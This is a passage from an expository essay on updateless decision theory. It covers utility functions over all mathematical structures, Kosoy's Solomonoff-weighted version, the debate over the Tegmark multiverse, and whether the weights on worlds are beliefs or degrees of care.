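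Fallenstein's other objection is that the agent's choice can depend on where zero falls on its utility scale. In standard theory, adding the same amount to every utility makes no difference. But suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. If the agent assigns 0 to worlds without itself, it presses the button when its own world is worth more than 0, and adding or subtracting a constant can reverse that choice. An agent that updates in the ordinary way never has to decide how good it is not to exist.

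An agent could still have such preferences, and an agent that cares only about itself might have something close to them. Fallenstein thinks these preferences then belong in the agent's utility function, and that the agent should follow UDT with that function. In Counterfactual Mugging, it would keep its $100 while still including the tails world in the calculation.

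## Preferences over all mathematical structures

An agent that follows UDT needs a list of worlds to have preferences about. Most of the examples so far came with a short list, such as heads and tails, or a real predictor and a fraud. Outside such examples, somebody has to decide which worlds to include. In the third example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai includes all mathematical structures.

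The example uses an idea from the physicist Max Tegmark, who sorted the universes that might exist into four levels. The first three are based on current physics and include distant regions of space and the branches of quantum mechanics. In Level IV, every mathematical structure exists physically, and our universe is one of them. A mathematical structure is a collection of objects with definite relations between them, such as the whole numbers with addition, or a space full of particles that obey a consistent set of laws. Dai has said that Tegmark's idea was one of his main inspirations for UDT.

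### Sentences in place of programs

A list of programs can't cover Level IV, because it includes structures that no program could generate. Dai suggests giving the agent a utility function over conjunctions of sentences in a formal set theory. Nearly all of mathematics can be stated in the language of set theory, and a conjunction joins several sentences with "and".

A vector of execution histories then becomes a conjunction. In the problem with the possible fraud, for example, <$1,000,000, $0> becomes "P1 pays $1,000,000 and P2 pays $0". The agent can still have preferences that don't reduce to separate preferences about each world, and it can also value sentences about structures that no program generates.

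The agent chooses as before, but with conjunctions instead of vectors. Dai describes this as optimising all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on the agent's decisions and that the agent can reason or form intuitions about. These limits exclude much of mathematics. For example, no output of S affects whether 17 is prime, so that fact can't favour one output over another.

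Dai's sketch is two short paragraphs long and leaves much unspecified. A finite conjunction describes only a small part of mathematics, and he doesn't say how its utility should relate to the utilities of longer conjunctions that add detail. For example, someone might be pleased to learn that P1 contains a library but horrified by the rest of P1's history.

It is also unclear how the agent should treat sentences that the axioms do not decide. If the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are consistent, they neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Some mathematicians think there is one true universe of sets, in which the hypothesis is either true or false. The agent could then have a preference about it but might never learn the answer. On another view, there are many universes of sets, the hypothesis is true in some and false in others, and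 Level IV contains them all. The agent then needs preferences about each kind of universe, because the hypothesis has no single truth value.

This hardly matters for the continuum hypothesis, since no decision seems to affect it. It matters more if the undecided sentence is about a program that calls S, such as the claim that the program runs forever. No consistent set of axioms that we could write down settles every such claim, so the agent has to rely on its mathematical intuition.

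### Why Dai makes this the default

Dai proposes Level IV as the default setting for a general decision theory. He argues that we cannot rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically. He adds that we may have direct preferences about these structures, whether or not they exist physically.

We have good reason to want a theory that could cope with the multiverse, because we cannot rule it out. This doesn't show that the multiverse is real, or even likely, and it doesn't force any agent to care about other structures. An agent convinced that only one program is real can give that program all the weight and ignore the others. The default therefore excludes very few preferences, but the agent's designer has to specify what the agent wants in every structure.

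An agent can consistently care about a structure directly, without believing that it exists physically. Suppose a program would simulate a person in agony if anyone ran it. Someone might wish that the program had a different history, even if nobody will ever run it. Dai's formalism can express this wish, and an agent can act on it if the program calls S. But the consistency of such a preference doesn't show that anyone has it, or should. Most people who object to agony object to its happening, and would say that nothing happens in a program nobody runs.

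The blogger Scott Alexander rejects that distinction in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*. A reader had objected that mathematical objects are necessary only within a game whose axioms we stipulate, whereas Tegmark needs them to exist independently of our minds. Alexander considers this a strong objection but thinks one can avoid it by denying that possible worlds differ from existing ones. If the description of a possible world includes conscious beings, then those beings are conscious, and nothing more is needed to make them real. He compares this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed figure that follows from a very simple formula and whose spirals have a definite shape although nobody put them there.

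If Alexander is right, someone who cares about real people has no reason to ignore people in a program that nobody runs. But his view makes Tegmark's claim less interesting. If "exists physically" just means "exists mathematically", the multiverse is real by definition, and someone who did not care about abstract structures has learned nothing that should change her mind.

### Universes as infinite sequences

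Vanessa Kosoy made the idea more precise in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015). She found it unclear how to define the collection of all mathematical structures, so she replaced it with the collection of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, treating each sequence as a universe. Some structures are too large to encode this way, but an agent receives only finitely many bits in a finite time. Kosoy therefore thinks an agent can treat larger structures as models that help explain its observations, without assuming that they exist at the fundamental level.

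The sequences need weights, and infinitely many universes can't all have the same positive weight if the weights are to sum to 1. Kosoy uses the Solomonoff measure, which is defined using a universal computer, one that can run any program. The computer reads an endless tape of random bits from a fair coin, and the weight of a set of sequences is the probability that it prints a sequence in that set. The tape has a 1 in 1,024 chance of beginning with a particular 10-bit program and about a one in a million chance of beginning with a particular 20-bit program, so sequences that short programs can print get the most weight.

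A utility function U assigns a number to every sequence, and its expected value is:

E(U) = the average of U(x) over all sequences x, using the Solomonoff measure as the weights

The agent never updates these weights. It scores each policy by its expectation of E(U), supposing it implements that policy. This outer expectation covers uncertainty about mathematics, as M does in Dai's formula. A policy can affect E(U) because some programs the coin can produce simulate universes that contain the agent.

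Kosoy's example is an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The agent wants gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. Its original utility function adds up the gliders at each time in the region it can influence, giving later ones less weight. To extend this function to every universe, Kosoy picks an encoding f that translates any history of the grid, even one that breaks the rules, into a binary sequence, with exactly one sequence for each history. The agent values a sequence by decoding it into a grid history, counting the gliders among the cells that follow the rules, and subtracting a penalty for cells that do not.

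This agent can care about a Game of Life that runs on a laptop in our universe. Suppose a program P prints a description of our universe, and a short program h finds the laptop in that description and reads off the game's cells. Running P and then h prints a sequence that f decodes into the game's grid. Since h is short, the sequence gets a sizable fraction of P's weight.

The framework restricts what an agent can want, because Kosoy requires utilities to be bounded. Otherwise, their average will usually be infinite or undefined. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, but a program only slightly longer can describe a universe with unimaginably more utility. One commenter doubted that a human's utility would be bounded in a universe where she lived forever. Kosoy replied that a bounded function can still reward living forever. It might give 1 − e^(−T/τ) for a life of T years, where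 τ is a constant, and 2 for an endless life.

Kosoy also excludes some bounded utility functions. Suppose an agent can press a button at any moment, and its utility is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. At each moment it loses nothing by waiting, so it may wait forever and get 0. Kosoy attributes this failure to the utility function. The later the agent presses the button, the longer its history matches the one in which it never does. Every history in which it presses has utility 1, but the history they approach has utility 0. Kosoy requires that utility never drop at the limit in this way, a condition called upper semicontinuity. This rules out an agent that cares only whether something eventually happens, no matter when. The reward for an endless life is allowed because utility jumps up at the limit.

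Even an agent whose utility function heavily discounts later events will care about the distant future more than that function suggests, because the far future of one universe also appears as the beginning of another sequence, where the agent counts it in full. In the comments, Dai questioned the implication that times with a simple description matter more than other times that are about equally distant.

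### Universes that no program can generate

The Solomonoff measure gives a single sequence positive weight only if some program can print it. This excludes, for example, any universe with a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Dai objected that the measure should give some weight to uncomputable universes. He suggested that replacing the universal computer with one that has an oracle would admit some of them, but he did not know how to make a UDT agent care about all mathematical structures.

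Kosoy replied that an agent that is itself a program has no use for such hypotheses. Suppose people find an alien device that seems to be a halting oracle. They can check its answers only in cases they can prove, say from ZFC. The simplest explanation of a perfect record, she argued, is that the device outputs whatever ZFC implies. Dai then supposed that the device also gives reasonable answers in cases ZFC does not settle, and always within a fixed time. A device that searched for proofs would sometimes fail to answer. Enough tests could rule out every simple theory the device might be using, and the hypothesis that it is a true oracle should become increasingly likely, unless the agent's prior gave that hypothesis no weight.

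Kosoy answered with a theorem that every testable sequence is computable. A sequence S is testable if some program, as it reads more and more of any sequence, becomes correctly certain whether that sequence is S. No amount of evidence could therefore single out an uncomputable universe in this way. This is a strong result about learning, but it doesn't settle what an agent should care about, since a universe could be uncomputable without anyone inside it being able to confirm this. Kosoy also holds that only computable objects exist at the fundamental level. Dai did not see how anyone could be certain of that, given how many mathematicians seem to think they study something real, and he did not want to build the assumption into an AI that might be unable to reason its way out of it.

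The same worry appeared in an older online discussion of the universal distribution, another name for the Solomonoff measure. Marchal, in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, quoted a writer who feared that an AI with this distribution would never accept uncomputable phenomena, whatever it observed. Marchal found this mysterious, because even Peano Arithmetic, a simple set of axioms for the whole numbers, is enough to show that such things exist. But an agent could prove that uncomputable functions exist and still give no weight to universes that contain a device for computing one, so it would choose as though no such device were possible.

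Kosoy's restrictions on utility let her handle undecided sentences. Dai had asked how an agent should decide whether to spend resources searching for a fast solution to a famously hard class of problems when it doesn't know whether the search will ever end. Kosoy said that under her restrictions the agent only needs to know whether the search will succeed by some finite time T, because a later success would not be worth the resources spent. A long enough calculation can always answer a question with a time limit. Dai's version defines utility over sentences of set theory and has no such limit, so its agent may care about questions that no calculation or proof can answer.

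### Controlling what a definition picks out

Another way to make Dai's idea precise is to use logic without probabilities. Vladimir Nesov's entry *Ambient Decision Theory* describes a variant of UDT that replaces the mathematical intuition module with first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements such as "every number has a successor", with rules for proving one statement from others. The entry emphasises that an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines.

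The definition "the whole numbers from 1 to 10 that agent() divides exactly" picks out ten numbers if agent() returns 1 and five if it returns 2, though the text of the definition is the same in both cases. An agent that cares how many numbers the definition picks out can reason about this and return the output it prefers. The definition of a universe could depend on the agent in the same way.

A few lines of logic can define a structure that no program could generate, so ambient decision theory doesn't have to exclude halting oracles from the start. But an agent that relies on proofs gets no guidance from a statement it can neither prove nor refute, whereas Dai's mathematical intuition is supposed to estimate how likely the statement is. The logic also doesn't determine how much the agent should care about one structure compared with another, so someone has to specify that separately.

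### Finding a happy person in a world program

Each of these proposals assumes that the agent's preferences are already about mathematical objects, so each depends on solving the open problem of translating human wishes into that form. Dai says that Level IV requires solving this problem in its most general form.

Suppose someone wants there to be more happy people. To give a UDT agent this preference, we need a function that takes a program's execution history and returns the number of happy people in it. A world program might store the state of every particle in a list of numbers and update the list at each step. The function would have to find the groups of numbers that make up a person, follow them as the person's atoms change, and decide which of the person's states count as happy. It would also have to give the same answer for another program that computes the same universe but stores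 the numbers in a different order or compresses them. On Level IV, it must also work in universes without particles.

If the function is too strict, it will miss people made of something unfamiliar. If it is too permissive, it will find people everywhere, because one could interpret almost any large body of data as a happy person by using a complicated enough rule.

Kosoy offers a partial answer to the second danger. She suggests that humans have an innate model of the world, mostly about people, their emotions and how they interact, and that this model could replace the Game of Life. The agent would look for the model in every universe, as the glider agent looks for its grid. It would care about anything that a simple decoding turns into a person, including biological humans and computer emulations of human brains. More complicated decodings would get much less weight. If it takes 20 more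 bits to read a person out of a cloud of gas than out of a brain, the person in the gas gets about a millionth of the weight of the person in the brain.

But gliders have an exact definition, unlike happy people. One commenter pointed out that most of the work lies in defining the encoding f, and that someone could design an f that produces gliders only when the universe has some silly property, so that the agent would in effect pursue that property. Kosoy replied that f can't create or lose information, and that changing f has no more effect than changing the universal computer that defines the Solomonoff measure. Either change can multiply a weight by up to about 2^K, where K is the length of the program that converts one version into the other. If K is 100, that limit is about 10^30.

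In ordinary prediction, people accept a factor of this size because evidence eventually corrects for it, but the commenter noted that no evidence corrects a mistake about what to value. Comparing f to the choice of computer doesn't help much either, since that choice is also open to abuse. Alexander notes that no programming language is neutral, and that one could invent a language in which the single bit "1" describes the whole Harry Potter universe.

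The same commenter worried about imperfect matches. A cosmic ray might flip a cell in the laptop's memory, and random noise might look like a grid that mostly follows the rules. The commenter preferred to give a predictor a ready-made simulation of the Game of Life and see which parts of the universe the predictor used it to predict. The commenter admitted that this has serious flaws, including that the predictor might build its own slightly different simulation and ignore the one provided.

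Even a perfect method of searching universes would need a correct description of what to search for. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* observes that people can use their preferences but can't state them in full. For example, someone can recognise that a friend is happy but can't write down the rule she uses to do so, and a formal agent would need that rule.

### The dispute over the multiverse

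In March 2025, Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science who works on algorithmic probability, challenged the appeal to Level IV. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, he considers an agent that chooses its policy from a standpoint before it existed, when it would have known nothing about its universe. A defender might say that such an agent would do best across the mathematical multiverse. Wyeth makes three objections:

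- There is no direct reason to believe in the multiverse. Agents reason about many computable worlds in order to succeed in the real one, and treating those worlds as real may mistake a feature of our thinking for a feature of reality.
- Even if the multiverse exists, an agent that could actually run might be unable to reason about it or form preferences over it.
- If such agents are possible, agents that care only about our universe should outcompete them here, and are probably the ones to worry about.

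He says that the crux for him is the lack of a reason to believe, though he thinks all three objections are fairly good.

Dai answered that he did not want to defend UDT as a whole. He had written in an earlier post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that he was unsure whether UDT was on the right track. But he thinks Level IV is a strong motivation for UDT or something like it, even for people who doubt that the multiverse is real. He argues that we can't confidently rule out that it exists or that we can care about it. We are also very uncertain about what we should value, so in his view we should give some credence to the idea that we ought to care about all of it. He concludes that we need to work out what caring about it would involve, and then weigh the result against our other moral views.

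This extends his 2009 argument to what we *should* care about. It supports doing the research but doesn't determine how much the multiverse should count in a decision once the research is done.

Dai also offered a positive reason to believe that everything exists. A very short program can run every possible program, by doing one step of the first, then a step of each of the first two, and so on. The whole collection is therefore simpler than most of its members, and it may be simpler to suppose that everything exists than that only our universe does. Wyeth replied that this begs the question, because it measures simplicity by the length of computer programs. He added that the advantage disappears once we try to predict what we will see. Suppose a program for our universe alone takes 1,000 bits and the program that runs everything takes 100. To make predictions with the shorter program, we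 also have to specify which of its countless universes is ours, and this takes roughly another 900 bits.

Dai responded that an infinite collection can be simpler than its members under any definition of simplicity that does not penalise size. He also asked why a single universe would happen to be suited to life. Wyeth doubted that anyone knows which other laws of physics would rule life out, and pointed out that a much smaller multiverse could also explain why our universe is suited to it. But he accepted that some collections are simpler than anything in them, and that we should take such a collection seriously if our universe is a typical member. He put the probability of a multiverse of roughly this kind at about 33%, and thought it nearly twice as likely that taking the idea seriously is a philosophical mistake, which a superintelligence would recognise. Dai could not see how even a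 superintelligence would rule the multiverse out.

Kosoy's version gives some support to Wyeth's doubt that any real agent could have such preferences, because no program can calculate the Solomonoff measure exactly. Even if the agent can ignore every structure that its choice does not affect, it still has to find the ones that its choice does affect.

The point about competition is a prediction about which agents will become powerful, and it leaves open whether their preferences are right. An agent that cares about every structure might also compete hard in our world, since resources are useful for most aims, but it would fall behind if it used those resources for the sake of other worlds. In a later exchange with Wyeth, Dai gave the example that such an agent might engage in acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that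 the other will do the same. If the multiverse is not real, the agent's trading partners are imaginary and it has wasted what it gave them. Dai doubted that human philosophers could resolve the question soon, and concluded that plans for making AI safe should not depend on the answer.

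## What the weights on worlds mean

When a UDT agent's utility is a sum over worlds, each world has a fixed weight, pr(Pi). Dai made this weight part of the agent's preferences, where most theories would use a probability. In December 2009, four months after proposing UDT, he asked what such a number could mean. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists four interpretations he had considered or held, with the problems he saw in each.

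| What is real | What a world's weight measures | Dai's objections |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | How strongly the agent believes that this is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive. We know nothing about the process that picks the real world, so we can't decide on a prior. |
| All possible worlds | How strongly the agent believes that it is in this one | Before observing anything, the agent has no reason to expect one world more than another, but the weights cannot all be equal. |
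| All possible worlds, to different degrees | How real the world is (its "measure" or "reality fluid") | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what makes them so. |
| All possible worlds | How much the agent cares about this one | It seems arbitrary which worlds to care about. |

Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem with all of them. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular way of assigning the weights contains some information. One could answer that people start with information that evolution built into their genes. Dai replies that we can trust those inherited expectations only if evolution worked roughly like Bayesian updating, which would itself need a prior.

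Dai leans towards interpreting the weights as how much an agent cares about each world, because this interpretation best allows for arbitrary weights. A belief is supposed to match something outside the believer, so an arbitrary belief is a defect, whereas people may be allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai also thinks this interpretation fits UDT well. But he admits that it may just add another hard problem to "values", "where it may never be solved". Somebody building an agent would still have to choose the weights, even if they are called values. In 2014 Dai said he was still unsure that caring was the right answer.

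### Why choices cannot separate weight from utility

Suppose one agent gives P1 a weight of 0.8 and P2 a weight of 0.2, and an act leads to an outcome it values at 10 in P1 and one it values at 40 in P2. A second agent gives both worlds a weight of 0.5 and values each outcome at 16.

| | Contribution of P1 | Contribution of P2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 16 |
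| Second agent | 0.5 × 16 = 8 | 0.5 × 16 = 8 | 16 |

The two agents will give every act the same score if the second agent's utilities are always 1.6 times the first agent's in P1 and 0.4 times the first agent's in P2. For example, suppose each can improve either the outcome in P1 from 10 to 12 or the outcome in P2 from 40 to 46, on the first agent's utility scale. After weighting, the first agent gains 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from improving P1 or 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 from improving P2. The second gains 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6 or 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, so both improve P1. Someone who saw all their choices could not tell whether either agent thought P1 was more likely or just cared more about what happened there.

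In general, choose any new positive weights qi that sum to 1, and replace each utility function ui with:

vi = (pr(Pi) / qi) × ui

Then qi × vi = pr(Pi) × ui for every world, so no score changes. This doesn't let an agent believe whatever it likes, because if its preferences stay the same, any change in a world's weight requires a matching change in the utilities there.

The rescaling has several limits:

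- **Utilities must be free to differ between worlds.** If an apple has to be worth the same in P1 and P2, the rate at which the agent trades apples in one world for apples in the other reveals the ratio of the weights. Savage's proof that preferences determine a single probability function relies on an assumption of this kind, which choices alone cannot confirm.
- **A world that affects the agent's choices cannot get a weight of zero.** No finite utility would restore its contribution.
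- **With infinitely many worlds, utilities may become unbounded.** Suppose world number n has a weight of 1/2^n, and we change this to 2/3^n. We then have to multiply the utilities in world 10 by about 29 and those in world 20 by about 1,660, and the factor keeps growing. Kosoy's version of UDT, which requires bounded utilities, would not allow this.
- **The agent's utility must be a sum over worlds.** The agent that wants a library in at least one world has no weights to rescale. Dai gives a similar example with fruit. An agent may pay a penny for a box that holds an apple in one world and an orange in the other, although it could have had an apple in both or an orange in both for free. He says that such an agent has no belief about which world is real.

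Within these limits, an agent's choices are compatible with all four interpretations, but the interpretation still affects what the weights should be. If a weight is a belief, it can be mistaken, and evidence can be a reason to change it. The planning argument for paying Omega therefore needs weights of another kind, such as degrees of care.

### Caring more about simple worlds

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, took the caring interpretation further in February 2014, in an imaginary conversation between A and B. A describes a simulated Game of Life in which creatures have built a civilisation and now face a doomsday device. A then says that the results will be kept secret, and later that the simulation has been cancelled. B still hopes that the creatures survive, because the rules determine what happens to them whether or not a computer calculates it. B's hope weakens only when A says that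 the rules take millions of bits to describe. B finds simple mathematics more beautiful, and so cares more about whether it contains good lives.

Dai had described the weights as how much one cares about each world, where all the worlds are real. In Garrabrant's dialogue between A and B, B doubts that calling a world real means anything. A objects that B then has no reason to expect an orderly world rather than a chaotic one. B answers that actions matter more to B in cases where the world looks simple, so B prepares for those cases, and asks how that differs from expecting them. A also asks why we find ourselves in a simple world if simple worlds are no more real than others. B replies that calling this unlikely already assumes a measure over worlds, but admits that the matter gets a bit fuzzy here.

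Slepnev asked where such preferences could come from. Evolution fits minds to their own environment, so he saw no reason why it would produce preferences across all possible environments. Garrabrant answered that his decisions don't depend on how much he cares about universes he cannot affect, so there was no selection pressure against that concern.

Other readers worried that it was unfair to care less about people because their physics is complicated. Dai suggested that one could care about everyone equally and still get much the same weights. The Solomonoff measure treats all the infinite tapes that a universal computer might read as equally likely, and one could also care about them equally. A simple universe would then get more care in total because more tapes produce it. Garrabrant said he thought of his own weights this way. But treating tapes equally is different from treating universes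 equally, and another computer would produce different universes from the same tapes.

In *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014), Benja Fallenstein, writing as Benya, objected to how steeply the weights fall as worlds get more complex. Suppose a bell rings, and everyone on Earth hears a voice announce that they live in a mathematical multiverse without a measure. If the program for this world needs 100 extra bits to produce the bell and the voice, the people in it matter about 10^30 times less than they would without those events. Fallenstein still considered a world with one disorderly event fairly simple, and did not want to discount it so heavily.

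The size of the discount on complicated worlds affects whether someone should act as if their own world is simple. Fallenstein argued that if all possible experiences occur, seeing order doesn't show that one's world is simple, because many complicated worlds have also looked orderly so far, and something may yet intervene in them. Someone who cares mostly about simple worlds should still act as if theirs is simple, because they lose little by their own standards if they are wrong. The more slowly their care falls off with complexity, the less reason they have to do so.

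A commenter replied that most complicated worlds look complicated, so finding ourselves in an orderly one should still surprise us, and a theory that led us to expect order would have a large advantage. B answered that nothing is surprising without a measure. This is consistent, but it means giving up a kind of explanation that science relies on, because we normally count it in a theory's favour if it makes what we see less surprising.

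Fallenstein also disagreed with Garrabrant's claim that he would act in much the same way if some worlds really had more reality than others. If there is a true measure of how real each world is, we don't know what it is. For example, infinite space and all the branches of quantum mechanics might be real while other mathematical structures are not. Someone who took seriously the possibility of a true measure would have to allow for several candidates and could be wrong about all of them.

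Daniel Kokotajlo, who had once tried to hold Garrabrant's view himself, objected more generally under Fallenstein's post that any theory can be made to recommend normal behaviour by choosing suitable values. Suppose someone believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter, and that the universe is so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere in it. He could defend his belief in the teapot by saying that he cares most about the copies of himself whose solar systems contain one. Kokotajlo suspected that Garrabrant didn't really value simplicity, and that he would happily go back to valuing all worlds equally if someone proved that simple worlds were objectively more real.

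Garrabrant accepted the prediction but not the conclusion. He said he gives each world a single weight, which he has to choose for himself because no correct one exists. If he learned of a correct weight, he would use it instead. He also accepted that his defence was no different in principle from the teapot believer's. From his point of view, simple worlds really do matter more, just as killing really is bad.

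Kokotajlo replied with an example of two groups that measure simplicity differently and so disagree about what a huge particle collider will show. On Garrabrant's view their disagreement is ethical, so the group that predicted wrongly could say it had only been preparing for the worlds it cared about most. This seems a real weakness in his view, because although the groups may make different choices beforehand, the result gives neither of them a reason to think its weights were wrong.

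### Which computer measures the programs

Weights based on simplicity depend on which universal computer runs the programs, and Dai asked in a 2009 post where the information in that choice came from. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) imagines a friend who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. A language with Bigfoot built in could make the friend's estimate reasonable, just as a language can be chosen that describes the Harry Potter universe in a single bit.

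The usual reply is that evidence eventually corrects for the choice of computer. Matolcsi points out that he doesn't have unlimited evidence and has to decide now whether to go next door.

The reply is also weaker for caring weights. Dai argued in a comment under Fallenstein's post that simplicity weights were attractive as an approximation. They could not be too far from the right prior, provided a program could compute that prior, and their predictions would approach the right ones as evidence came in. He saw a partial analogy for care. A human brain holds a finite amount of information, so nobody can spread their care over the multiverse in a way that differs too much from simplicity weights. An agent with those weights will therefore seem fairly reasonable to us even though it has the wrong values.

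Two UDT agents that measure simplicity on different computers give worlds different weights. In problems where a UDT agent and an updating agent make the same choices, the two UDT agents will come to bet alike as they gather evidence. But when an act also affects worlds in which the agent never makes its present observations, as in Counterfactual Mugging, those worlds keep their original weights, so no amount of evidence removes the disagreement. Dai was wary of saying that we should care more about simple worlds, and suspected that we first need a better account of what it means for people to have values.

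### Why not care only about worlds that suit us?

If the weights are values, it seems a person could choose weights that favor pleasant worlds. A commenter under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* said that the difference between a creationist and a rational atheist would then be a matter of taste. He said that simplicity weights allow horrible things to happen to him, including his death, and asked why he shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, under which everything turned out as he wanted.

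Dai answered that moral philosophy has to supply the weights, as it supplies the utility function, and that rationality then determines which decisions follow. The wishful prior isn't the one people have, so they don't adopt it. They also care about worlds where things go badly and want to make those worlds better. For the same reason, nobody changes their utility function to give everything infinite utility.

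Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and has a 1 in 10 million chance of paying $1,000,000. An agent whose weights match those odds expects to lose about 90 cents by buying the ticket, so it doesn't buy it. If it changed its weights so that half its care went to the worlds where it wins, it would buy the ticket. But by its present weights that would be a mistake, because it would leave the agent $1 poorer in nearly all the worlds it cares about. The agent therefore has no reason to change its weights.

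The commenter argued that there are infinitely many possible worlds where he wins easily, so he still saw no reason to worry about the ones that are hard to improve. He added that in some worlds people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin is covered in red paint, and he could find no reason to give simple worlds special attention. Dai asked whether he would start putting all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai said, he already cares more about simple worlds. Dai thought that wishful thinking comes from an evolved flaw that rewards people for expecting good things even when their reasoning is bad. On this account, a wishful thinker has an ordinary prior but draws the wrong conclusions from it.

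The commenter agreed that this was a good point but said it left out what he would actually experience. When he was younger he had tried wishing for things, without success. He took this as evidence that his future would also follow the simple pattern, as though one simple world were the real one. Dai suggested that this may be how it feels to be an algorithm that cares more about simpler worlds.

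In a comment under Fallenstein's post, Nesov similarly argued that evolution removed minds that expected things to happen because they had never happened before, and left minds that expect simple patterns. The resulting weights differ between agents, but they are still a standard for how each agent should think. Nesov acknowledged that this argument is circular, because he used his own preference for simplicity to choose an explanation based on evolution in simple worlds over one based on magic in strange worlds.

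These replies explain why people with ordinary weights shouldn't switch to wishful ones, but they don't show that an agent with wishful weights from the start would be making a mistake. It would buy lottery tickets all its life and lose in nearly every world we care about, but do well by its own weights. If we think such an agent is wrong about the world, beyond having odd values, we have a reason to doubt that the weights only reflect how much an agent cares about each world.

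### Carlsmith on weighting people by program length

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a proposal that extends simplicity weights from worlds to the people in them. A person gets more weight if a shorter program can describe their world and then find them in it. Dai originated the idea in the late 1990s but has since rejected it.

Carlsmith imagines a million identical people called Joe, in white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. Suppose the shortest program finds a Joe by his room number, written in binary, and each extra digit divides his weight by three. The number 1 has one binary digit, 10 has four (1010), and 100 has seven (1100100), so the Joe in room 1 gets 27 times the weight of the Joe in room 10 and 729 times the weight of the Joe in room 100.

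If the weights are beliefs, each Joe should think he is far more likely to be in room 1 than in room 10. Carlsmith sees no reason why the length of a binary number should affect where a Joe is likely to be. If the weights measure care, he finds them ethically dubious, because all the Joes are equally real and suffer equally. Someone with these weights might give the Joe in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the arm of the Joe in room 100. Carlsmith grants that such preferences are coherent, but compares them to caring more about people in green hats.

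He grants that the shortest program probably wouldn't use room numbers. But some feature would make certain people easier to find, and he doubts it would be any more respectable than room numbers. He also thinks nobody can tell what the proposal recommends in a given case. When someone roughly estimates the effect of a negative medical test, they do a shortened version of the ideal Bayesian calculation. But when he tries to guess which of all possible programs is the shortest, he feels he is making something up.

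This is an argument against measuring a person's importance by program length. Someone can reject that rule and still have caring weights, which might treat all the Joes in a world equally. Carlsmith is also sceptical of caring weights, and wonders whether people who reduce belief to care ever fully apply the idea.

### Matolcsi's case against probabilities

Matolcsi agrees with Carlsmith that simplicity is a poor guide to what matters, but he concludes that we should give up probabilities for some questions. One of the two ways he considers to define probabilities starts from a formal prior such as the Solomonoff measure. He objects to the arbitrary choice of computer and to the assumption that some program produces everything we observe. He also worries that a formal prior could make it likely that we are in a simulation, since we seem to live at an unusually important time in our species'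 history. This could happen if advanced civilisations ran many brief simulations of such times. Even our estimate of the chance of rain would then depend mostly on guesses about who runs the simulation.

The other way is to define a probability by the odds at which a person would bet. This makes it hard to separate weight from utility. Suppose we test whether someone thinks hyperinflation is more than 10% likely by having her choose between $1 if it doesn't happen and $10 if it does. She may choose the $1 even if she considers hyperinflation quite likely, because $10 would then buy almost nothing. Paying in chocolate instead raises the question of whether eating the same piece twice, with no memory of the first time, is worth twice as much.

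Matolcsi's best definition of probability uses a prize whose value should not depend on the event, such as a new happy planet that appears far away and is unaffected by anything on Earth. If he is indifferent between getting the planet if hyperinflation happens and getting it with a 10% random chance, his probability of hyperinflation is 10%. This definition works for rain and hyperinflation, but it fails for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because the planet could appear inside or outside the simulation. For such questions, he declines to give a probability and asks which decision depends on the answer.

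One commenter thought that these examples count against particular definitions of probability, not the concept itself, and that any replacement would also need a prior. The second point seems right, since Matolcsi says he needs a way to compare an act's consequences across infinitely many possible worlds. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he does this with caring weights. He divides his care among many ways of spreading importance over worlds and moments, and each way can contribute only a limited amount of utility. If one way has 2% of his care, learning that space contains a hundred times as many stars doesn't raise that share.

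Unlike Garrabrant, he distributes only about 0.1% of his care among worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. He finds it about as appealing to weight worlds by how dramatic they are, with 1/2 for the most dramatic, 1/4 for the next, and so on. He considers it cheating to start by caring only about simple worlds, because people came to like simplicity after seeing how well simple laws explained what they observed. If a voice from a burning bush told him that he was in the most just and merciful of worlds, he wouldn't want to reply that he had already picked his prior.

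Matolcsi still behaves much as other people do because most of his influence is on simple worlds, even though they get only 0.1% of his care. He sees an orderly world, so his acts affect simple worlds directly. Acting well here might also help the dramatic worlds in some hidden way. For example, a god in one of them might have created our world to find good people. But many other kinds of world could just as well be the hidden route, so he gives this one 0.1%, then divides by four because such stories are contrived. His influence through hidden routes is then about 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25, or 0.025%, compared with 0.1% for direct influence, so hidden routes make up about 20% of his total influence. He lowers this share to about 1% because he seems to live at a crucial time in an ordinary physical history and has little idea what would help the other worlds.

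Matolcsi's observations change what he can affect without changing what he cares about, as a UDT agent's do. But the result depends heavily on numbers he admits are more or less made up. If he gave the hidden routes 10% instead of 0.1%, they would account for about 96% of his influence before the later reductions, and he might have good reason to live quite differently. Kokotajlo's complaint that one can always choose values to recommend normal behaviour applies here too. Matolcsi calls his figures a current best guess and hopes to work out the exact weights later, together with the rest of his moral values.

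## Many copies of the agent, and selfish preferences

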